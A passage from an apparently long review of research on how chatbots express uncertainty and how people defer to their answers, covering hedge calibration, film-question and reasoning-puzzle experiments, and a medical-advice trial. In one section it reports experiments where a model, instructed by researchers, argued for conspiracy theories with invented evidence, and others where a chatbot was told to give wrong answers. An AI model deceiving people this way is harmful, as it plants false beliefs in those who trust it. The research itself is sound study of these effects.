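|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, hedge inside the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trained, hedge after the answer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The largest model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions and the version, which is a small loss compared with the large gain. Training took only about two and a half hours on a single chip, after 15 hours of preparing the text.

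The method trains a model without correct answers, which makes it inexpensive but limits what readers can learn from the hedges. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to call it certain. The table also produces some strange sentences. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, one model responded after training, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." A person who thought a name unlikely would usually say they didn't know, or offer it as a guess.

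The training can also go out of date. If developers later teach the model more facts, it may still express doubt about things it now answers consistently. Yona and colleagues therefore argue that the examples must be updated as the model's knowledge changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the outputs its developers want.

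### What readers take a hedge to mean

A high faithfulness score means that the model's words match a table, but readers interpret those words in their own way. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people were less confident in it, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

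Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This may be because "it's not clear" can mean that doctors disagree, whereas "I'm not sure" plainly refers to the chatbot's own uncertainty. If so, removing the word "I" to make a chatbot seem less human might also weaken its warnings.

In the Irvine experiments, too, readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. But readers can still misjudge an answer if they and the model attach different probabilities to the same phrase. Duan and colleagues used earlier psychological studies to list the probabilities people attach to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. People put "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. Models often use words like "possible" at much higher levels of confidence than people do, so a reader who takes "possible" to mean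 roughly even odds may reject an answer that is probably right.

If a model's hedges all stand for nearly the same confidence, as Liu and Cohan found, readers are likely to underrate answers marked "possible" and overrate those marked "very likely". Suppose the model's confidence is about 70% when it uses either phrase. People usually take "possible" to mean about 50% and "very likely" to mean about 85%, so their estimates would be about 20 points too low for the first and 15 points too high for the second.

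People also disagree with each other about how much confidence these phrases express. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had a model write answers expressing varying degrees of certainty in seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each wording might express.

| Language | Average lower limit | Average upper limit |
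|---|---|---|
| English | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| French | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| German | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Italian | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Japanese | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Averaging weak and strong phrases together makes the differences between languages look small. The differences were largest for the least and most certain phrases. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher values than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower values. A chatbot that translated its hedges word for word could therefore express a different degree of doubt in each language.

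Only seven to ten people per language provided usable ratings, and the model wrote separate phrases for each language, so some of the differences may come from the phrases rather than the speakers. Terranova and colleagues probably underestimate how much people disagree, because they excluded anyone who gave a minimum below 40% to a high-certainty phrase or a maximum above 60% to a low-certainty one. This removes careless participants, but also careful ones who interpret the phrases in unusual ways. Even after these exclusions, the average English speaker gave a range of 23 points for a single wording.

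In multiple-choice tests, Terranova and colleagues found that the models' stated percentages were less well calibrated than their verbal hedges, and that both were less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities. So although a percentage is less vague than a hedge, a chatbot that writes "85% sure" may currently be giving readers a worse estimate of how likely it is to be right.

### Whether people would tolerate so much doubt

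Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. In their simulation, a model that got 75 of 100 answers right had to withhold 39 of those (52%) to reach an error rate of 5%. To express its uncertainty faithfully, it might instead give those 39 answers with a hedge, along with most of the wrong ones. About 60 of its 100 answers would then be hedged, and nearly two-thirds of those would be right. A reader who checked several and found no errors could reasonably start ignoring the hedges.

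Graded hedges would help, since "very likely" on an answer that is right nine times in ten leaves the reader less to work out than "I'm not sure". But models would have to use different phrases for different levels of confidence, which current models do poorly. More accurate models would also need fewer hedges. If a model hedged every answer equally, its hedges would give no information about individual answers, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge, and readers would be right to ignore them.

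They reply to the objection partly by limiting the proposal to facts. A poem doesn't need hedges, and in a long answer the model could hedge only the date or line of code that is in doubt. They also compare a chatbot to a doctor, who doesn't know everything but whom patients value for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. An imperfect source can still earn trust if people can rely on it when it sounds sure.

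The comparison with a doctor is persuasive as a goal, but it requires answers without hedges to be reliable. Faithful uncertainty allows a model to state a wrong answer confidently if it gives that answer consistently, whereas a patient would soon lose faith in a doctor whose firm diagnoses were often wrong. Yona and colleagues also propose calling only confident errors hallucinations, so that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge becomes a hypothesis. This describes the model's honesty well, but a reader who acts on the hypothesis without checking it still ends up with the wrong answer.

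They offer no data from users, and the available experiments had mixed results. Kim's participants heeded the hedges and did better as a result. In the much larger experiment by Warren and colleagues, a signal of low confidence barely lowered people's ratings of an answer. Neither experiment shows whether people would keep using a chatbot that often admitted doubt. Kim's participants lost some confidence in the system, which was sensible given its errors, but paying customers who felt the same way could switch to a more decisive rival. Yona and colleagues recognize that users would also have to change, by coming to expect doubt from a chatbot and learning to interpret it. Users of current models have little chance to learn this, because the same hedge can mean different things in different subjects.

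## The film-question experiments: why people with a chatbot stop saying "I don't know"

A chatbot that sounds sure of everything would do less harm if its readers doubted its answers. *Suspension of judgment* means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as when someone asked for a museum's closing time says "I don't know". It is the human counterpart of a model's abstention. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still suspend judgment when a chatbot offers them an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people got six hard questions about films and could decline to answer any of them.

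The questions were about small visual details, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write about such details online, so a model trained on text has little to learn them from. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time.

Marcoccia and colleagues wanted the chatbot's advice to be wrong. People who stop saying "I don't know" when they have a chatbot that is usually right may simply have found a good source, and following it is sensible. If the chatbot is nearly always wrong, they have learned nothing from it, and they answer more often only because it gives them an answer.

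Stronger models did better on the same questions. In July 2026 the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These models often got the other details right, but all three were wrong about Monica's vehicle, a blue Toyota Aygo. Their answers were a scooter (ChatGPT), no car (Gemini) and a different Toyota (Claude). The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice and don't show how often a good chatbot gives it.

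### Fewer refusals and fewer right answers

In Study 1a, one group could send each question to the model and read its reply before answering, while the other group worked without AI. People without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stock replies saved from the first run. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%.

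Studies 2 to 4 used the same stock replies and also recorded how many answers were right. In each study, half the participants earned money for accuracy.

| Study | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
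| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI gave many more answers but got fewer right. In the unpaid half of Study 4, wrong answers rose from 38 to 92 per 100 questions. Of the roughly 54 extra wrong answers, about 33 replaced an "I don't know" and about 20 replaced a right answer that people would have known or guessed without the AI's advice.

The researchers had saved three replies to each question and showed each participant only one, chosen at random. The model's three replies to a question about which animal is on the bow of the pirates' ship in the Asterix films were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Anyone who saw all three would have realized that the model was guessing, as with Adam Kalai's birthday.

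One of the 18 stock replies was right according to the researchers' answer key (a turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green), and another was partly right (white uniforms, but with the wrong trim). Someone who copied every reply would have scored between 6% and 11%. The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%, so most people in those groups probably copied most of the replies they saw.

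Participants with AI could have copied its answer without believing it, especially when a mistake carried no penalty. The researchers also counted a hesitant reply such as "green?" as an answer. But in Study 2, participants rated their confidence after every question on a scale from 0 to 100. The unpaid group without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right. The unpaid group with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, this group was overconfident by 66 points.

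Marcoccia and colleagues find this striking because people usually give advice too little weight. In earlier experiments, people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward an adviser's. But they had typically written down that estimate before seeing the advice, which gave them something to defend. Many of the film participants probably had no answer of their own to defend.

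### What payment for accuracy changed

Paid participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while writing "I don't know" cost nothing. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong, as under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for models with a threshold of 0.5. Someone who followed advice that was right one time in ten would lose an average of 8 cents a question, or 48 cents over the six questions.

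In Study 2 the researchers announced the payment rule once, at the start, and it had no clear effect on how often people declined to answer. In Study 3 they repeated the rule beside every question, and the rate of declining rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but none of the three studies with payment supported this.

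Payment also made people use the advice less. In Study 3, paid participants asked for it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere. But if payment had led many people to use a search engine, the group without AI should have improved too, and in Studies 3 and 4 it didn't.

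Even so, the advice cost participants money. In Study 3, paid participants with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents a question. Those without AI got 27% right and 32% wrong, losing about half a cent a question.

In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically beside every question, like an AI summary above search results. The results were about the same as in Study 3, so people didn't have to seek the advice out for it to affect them.

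### Errors planted in reasoning puzzles

People either remember a film detail or they don't, but they can check the answer to a reasoning puzzle by working it out. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known item of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

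Participants with AI could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, on every puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In Study 1, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71.0% when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Participants opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the faulty advice. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that the researchers were struck by both how often participants used the chatbot and how often they followed its advice, since using it was optional.

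The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, however. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them must have fallen for the same tempting answer, so some of those who followed the faulty advice would have made the mistake anyway. A fairer measure of the harm is the drop in accuracy of about 14 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%.

Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half its answers were wrong. People who got more faulty answers were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

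In Study 3, half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Faulty advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Puzzles solved without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles solved, AI correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
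| Puzzles solved, AI faulty | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The AUC follows from the first two rows, as it did for Readers A, B and C. It rose about as much as it did for the Irvine readers when the wording matched the model's confidence, even though these participants had no such signal. They rejected faulty advice more often without rejecting correct advice more often, so, unlike Reader B, they didn't just become more suspicious.

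Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, so their results can't show which of the two helped. In everyday use, nobody marks each answer a moment after a user accepts it. Faulty advice also remained costly. Paid participants solved 64.2% of the puzzles they did without AI and 45.5% of those with faulty advice, a loss of 19 points, while unpaid participants lost 12. (The figures for working alone come from one puzzle per person, so they are rougher than the others.)

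### Cognitive surrender and epistemia

Shaw and Nave call the pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but still directs the work, as when an accountant uses a calculator. For Freire and colleagues, the difference is whether the output replaces the user's judgment or supports it.

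The distinction between surrender and offloading is clear in theory but hard to measure. When people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they adopted the answer 73% of the time, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, which counts as offloading, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time. These figures are based only on people's answers, so someone who studied the explanation and missed the flaw counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copied the answer without reading it.

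The differences between people do suggest that effort matters. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed demanding thought, were less likely to adopt a wrong answer, while those who trusted AI more were more likely to. When people had only 30 seconds per puzzle, the share of faulty answers they rejected and corrected also fell, to about 6%.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, introduced a related term, *epistemia*, for when plausible wording replaces checking whether a claim is well supported. They describe the result as "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment." They think generated answers make this more likely than search engines did, because a chatbot gives the user one finished answer instead of several documents to compare.

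A user who believes a correct closing time only because the sentence reads well still has epistemia, so making chatbots more accurate wouldn't eliminate it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think good answers are part of the danger because they make checking seem optional.

This is a useful warning, but people take most of what they know from sources they haven't checked, including doctors, textbooks and timetables. Accepting a timetable isn't a failure of judgment if timetables have usually been right. To show that trust in a chatbot is worse, one has to show that it depends on how the chatbot words its answers rather than on how often they have been right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, like some supporters of the bullshit argument, also go too far in claiming that nothing inside a model distinguishes true continuations from false ones.

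*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) accepts much of the diagnosis but defends plausibility, because every inquiry has to start from a plausible hypothesis. Problems arise when people treat a plausible answer as the end of the inquiry and lose sight of its uncertainty. For example, "Monica drives a Fiat 500" is a reasonable guess about an Italian comedy, but it becomes a problem when someone writes it down as fact and stops questioning it.

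### Whether fluency was the cause

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to reply. Their data fit that explanation, but they didn't vary how fluent the answer was. One group saw a well-written answer and the other saw none, so the difference could come from having any answer at all. Shaw and Nave didn't vary fluency either, but they list it among the factors that probably affect surrender.

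Marcoccia and colleagues name two other explanations. People may trust AI, or having an answer available may make the downside of committing to one seem smaller. The evidence for trust is somewhat better than the evidence for fluency, since people who trusted AI more followed more of the faulty advice in Shaw and Nave's study. But this is only a correlation, and people may trust AI partly because it writes well.

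The film questions would make a good test of whether fluency or trust in AI stops people from saying "I don't know". In one of the stock replies, Monica drives a 2007 Fiat 500, which is "a notable part of her character's practical and resourceful nature". An experimenter could show some people this reply, others just "Fiat 500", and others the same answer in clumsy English. The experimenter would tell half of each group that the answer came from a chatbot and the other half that it came from a stranger. If people who saw just "Fiat 500" and were told it came from a stranger said "I don't know" as rarely as people who saw the full reply and were told it came from a chatbot, neither fluency nor trust in AI would be needed to explain the result.

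The Irvine experiments suggest that wording would make some difference, since longer explanations and the phrase "I am sure" raised readers' confidence. But even the readers who saw only one sentence were given an answer, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain without polished wording.

### Whether deferring is a mistake

Both experiments can make a sensible habit of trusting chatbots look foolish, because the researchers chose questions the model would fail or told it to give wrong answers. Participants didn't know this. They had only their experience of chatbots to go on, and chatbots are mostly right on everyday questions.

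Suppose a chatbot is right nine times in ten on ordinary questions. Under the 10-cent rule, following it earns an average of 8 cents a question, as much as following the film advice loses. If one question in twenty is like the film questions, someone who follows every answer earns an average of 7.2 cents a question. Someone who could recognize the film questions and decline them would earn 7.6 cents. The extra 0.4 cents would hardly justify the effort of examining every question.

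As with Readers A and B, accepting every answer stops making sense once errors cost enough. If a wrong answer costs a dollar instead of 10 cents, someone who follows the chatbot on ordinary questions loses an average of a cent per question.

In the film experiments, people's choices were also consistent with their beliefs. In Study 2, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that had been accurate, answering would have earned them nearly 5 cents a question. Their mistake came before the choice to answer, when they assumed that a chatbot that does well on other questions would know what car Monica drives. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls this kind of error a fallacy of composition, in which people infer general competence from competence at particular tasks. Its example is someone who relies on a companion chatbot for safe help during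 a mental health crisis.

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and their figures support this, although the word "surrender" suggests otherwise. The chatbot raised average accuracy in Study 1 from 45.8% to about 51%, even though half its answers were wrong. If people kept using it the same way, they would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than 36% of the time. People gained 25 points from deferring when the chatbot was right, which is more than they lost when it was wrong. This counts against the conclusion Wharton Executive Education (2026) draws from the study, that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI."

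The effect of payment is evidence against the view that people's deference to the chatbot was entirely reasonable. Paid participants in the film experiments asked for less advice and got more answers right. If unpaid participants had been following the chatbot because they judged it the best policy, payment should not have changed how often they followed it. In the puzzle experiment, feedback could have taught people that the chatbot was wrong half the time, but that alone would have made them follow less of its correct advice too, and they followed more of it. They were able to spot some of the errors but hadn't tried hard enough without an incentive. Saving effort is reasonable when nothing is at stake, but people could easily carry the habit over to questions that matter.

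### Students who ignored good advice

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied people using a chatbot that had not been set up to give wrong answers. In autumn 2023, 182 university students used ChatGPT-4 on quizzes in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health, which produced 315 conversations. ChatGPT was factually wrong in 17.8% of them.

Students got the answer wrong after ignoring correct and relevant advice in 46 conversations, and after following wrong advice in only 13. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students didn't over-rely on AI. On this evidence, a campaign to make them more suspicious of it could have done more harm than good.

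But ChatGPT gave correct, relevant advice far more often than wrong advice, so students had many more chances to make the first mistake. They made it in 46 of 212 cases (22%) and the second in 13 of 56 (23%). They followed 62% of the correct, relevant advice and 54% of the wrong advice, for an AUC of about 0.54. The students were less trusting than Shaw and Nave's participants but no better at telling good advice from bad.

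Ignoring correct, relevant advice may not have hurt their results much either. Half of those who followed it still got the answer wrong, and 43% of those who ignored it got the answer right. One student who followed the advice, for example, got the correct formula relating heat to entropy but divided by 20, apparently the temperature in Celsius, instead of 293, the same temperature in kelvin.

These figures are approximate, because another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each piece of advice was correct and whether the student had followed it. Its labels agreed with human ones in just over 85% of a test sample. The students also had little experience of ChatGPT, which had suddenly replaced the human tutors they were used to. Students who now use chatbots every day may follow much more of the advice. Still, the study shows that people don't automatically defer to a fluent answer. How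 much they defer depends on what they are used to and who else they could ask.

### False beliefs that a correction can undo

Deferring to a chatbot is also less dangerous if people can recover from its mistakes. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that they can. In the first experiment, a model without safeguards argued for a conspiracy theory and raised participants' belief in it by an average of 13.6 points out of 100. Participants then learned that the model had misled them and had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, which left it nearly 6 points lower than before the experiment.

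One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. This rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

This shows that false beliefs from a chatbot needn't be permanent, but it doesn't show that people had learned to recognize them. The participant who went from 49% to 99% and then to 10% may have believed a fluent model both times. It helped that the correction was true and that participants had good reason to discount a source that had admittedly deceived them. The correction also came immediately, from someone who knew exactly which claims were false, and ordinary users rarely get that kind of help.

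Across the four experiments, people with more trust in AI changed their minds more readily in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Frequent users may have learned some caution from experience. But a general resistance to persuasion, like Reader B's wariness, could also keep people from accepting a correction.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments helped more selectively. Its case for a conspiracy then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its case against one remained about as effective as before. The remaining effect is harder for readers to guard against, because the model could still mislead them by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, and checking each sentence would not have exposed the false conclusion.

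## The medical-advice trial: what is lost between user and chatbot

In the film and puzzle experiments, people often went wrong because the chatbot gave them a wrong answer. A trial led by the University of Oxford found that people can also go wrong with a chatbot that is able to give the right answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

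In a trial held in the autumn of 2024 in the UK, 1,298 adults read descriptions of medical problems and imagined having them. For each, they chose a level of care, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The ten scenarios included gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and bleeding around the brain. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care, and four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also contained irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

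The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
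|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | over 40% | no significant difference from people with a model |

The "over 40%" figure comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The marking was lenient, since people only had to name one condition from the doctors' list, but those with a chatbot still did worse than those without one. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Yet GPT-4o's users were more willing than the group without a chatbot to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

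The participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take more care over the answer. But this applies to every group, so it doesn't explain why people did better with a search engine than with a chatbot.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much went missing before the chatbot replied and how much afterwards.

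| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points when users described the problem to the chatbot instead of researchers doing so. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's final answer. So in about half or more of the conversations where the chatbot named a relevant condition, the user's final answer didn't include one.

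The researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine did not. One person with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains but not where the pain was or how often it came. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, the chatbot suggested indigestion.

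The models made some of the errors themselves. In two conversations, the model first gave a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, the model focused too heavily on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One model gave a British participant part of an American phone number to call, and then the Australian emergency number.

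The second loss bears more directly on whether people can tell good answers from bad. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were right. Of the conditions people gave in their final answers, 38.7% were right, hardly better than the 34% or so expected if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two people seem to have judged the chatbot by its manner, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

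It isn't clear why so many people dropped a correct suggestion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) classes the trial among those that measured what people relied on, but not whether they doubted or checked it. A participant may have disbelieved the suggestion, overlooked it, or thought that one condition was enough. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

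Developers' usual tests would probably have missed this problem. When the researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. On questions from medical licensing exams, the models sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of their users got the scenario right.

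### One headache and two answers

In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. It is caused by a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding into the space around the brain), and he needs emergency care.

One participant told GPT-4o that he had a terrible headache, that his neck was too stiff to look down and that light hurt his eyes. All of this was accurate, but he didn't mention that the pain had started suddenly. He had no particular reason to think this mattered, because most people don't distinguish between bad headaches by how they start.

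GPT-4o's reply expressed sympathy and suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended a dark, quiet room, water and a painkiller, and a visit to a health professional if the symptoms continued or got worse. It included no questions about when the headache had started or how quickly it had come on. A real patient who followed this advice could have died.

Another participant with the same scenario described a sudden headache, their worst ever, along with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain hemorrhage.

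The word "suddenly" may not explain the different advice, though a doctor would certainly have wanted to know it. The second participant also called the headache the worst ever and asked for a course of action. GPT-4o chooses its words partly at random, so the same message might have produced different advice on another try. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why such small changes had so large an effect.

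Both replies were clear and well written, and the first participant couldn't have told from his reply that it depended on a fact missing from his description. Knowing that GPT-4o names a relevant condition in about 95% of cases wouldn't have helped him either, because that figure is for complete descriptions written by doctors, and his was incomplete.

### What each side takes for granted

A patient who tells a doctor about a headache expects questions. If the doctor gives advice without asking any, the patient infers that the doctor has heard enough. This is pragmatic content, like the visitor's inference that the museum clerk has grounds for the closing time. The inference is sensible with a doctor because doctors have learned which facts matter and would ask for a missing one. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which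 the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

A chatbot can give advice whether or not it has enough information, so users can't tell from a lack of questions whether they have told it enough. The participant with the headache could easily have taken GPT-4o's reply to mean that his three symptoms were sufficient.

A doctor knows that patients leave things out because they don't know what is important, and doesn't assume that a headache came on slowly just because the patient didn't say it was sudden. GPT-4o's first reply, however, answers the user's message as if it described the whole case. Some users made this worse by asking narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which invited an answer mostly about stress.

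Participants weren't asked what they assumed, so this explanation is an interpretation. Some may have typed short messages to finish sooner. The explanation also fits the first loss better than the second, in which the right condition was already on the screen. There the chatbot may have failed by listing several possibilities without making clear which were urgent or likely.

### Clarifying questions

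The obvious remedy is for chatbots to ask users for more context. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told The Star that users shouldn't have to craft the perfect question. People also seem to like being asked. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots and rated the one that sought more context as more helpful and relevant.

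In *SymptomAI*, Google researchers Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking questions also makes the chatbot more accurate. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with symptoms of their own to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user. Among participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the chatbot's top five suggestions included that diagnosis 78% of the time for versions that followed a doctor's standard questions and 72% for those that chose their own. On average, the interviewing versions were 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead.

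This deals with the first loss in the Oxford trial but not the second, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what the user concluded from it. Another experiment suggests that a chatbot's questions could make people worse at drawing conclusions from its answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, each with three firm requirements. For half the participants, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed what they said. Everyone saw one chatbot answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

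In one task, for example, the participant needs a smart lock installed within a week. The chatbot asks whether she wants to install it herself or have someone else do it. She chooses to do it herself, and the chatbot recommends a lock that she can install but that takes two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
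| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The AUC, which follows from the two rows above it, hardly changed. The questions made people more likely to accept every answer, good or bad, which is the reverse of what happened to Reader B. Some of this was reasonable, since the answers now suited their preferences and fewer people asked for changes as a matter of taste. But the extra trust was mostly misplaced. People accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the mistake was in a part the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the chatbot didn't change significantly.

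A patient might reason in the same way. If a chatbot asks where the pain is and how long it has lasted, its advice will seem to come from a proper examination, and the patient will be more confident that it has heard enough. If the questions are good, that confidence is also more likely to be justified.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the answers in advance, so their questions could not make the chatbot any more accurate. The experiment therefore measured the cost of asking without the main benefit. The two can be set against each other. If people accept 39% of wrong answers without questions and 52% with them, asking reduces the number of errors people accept as long as it cuts the chatbot's errors by more than a quarter:

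1 − 39/52 = 0.25

The accuracy figures from Breda and colleagues imply that interviewing users cut errors by more than a third. This suggests that chatbots should ask questions before giving medical advice, even if users then check the advice less. That conclusion relies on the big assumption that people would react to medical questions as they did to questions about locks and earbuds.

### What physicians saw in diabetes advice

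A chatbot's answer can also leave out information. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) collected 784 questions that 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China recalled asking chatbots. They asked four models 66 of these questions, and seven physicians scored the answers out of 120 for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and practical use.

ChatGPT averaged 103 points, DeepSeek 98, ERNIE Bot 88 and Kimi 86. Together they averaged 99 on factual questions, such as what a blood test measures, but only 88 on questions about taking medication. The physicians often complained about omissions. One answer described the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but understated the need to stop taking it before certain scans. Another gave the pros and cons of a ketogenic diet without clearly warning people with kidney disease against it. If the chatbot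 had asked about kidney disease, it could have warned the people who needed it.

The patients gave chatbots 9.1 out of 10 for convenience and 8.1 for overall satisfaction, but only 5.6 for personalization. So they had noticed the advice was generic, but not necessarily that this could make it dangerous. Chen and colleagues use the term *fluency illusion* for the way polished language can give clinical content more authority than it deserves. ERNIE Bot got the highest marks of the four chatbots for practical, step-by-step instructions, even though the physicians judged its factual content poor where safety was at stake.

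The study doesn't show that patients fell for this illusion. They rated chatbots in general and never saw the answers that the physicians scored, and nobody varied the wording. The idea comes mainly from the physicians, who were describing a risk to other people.

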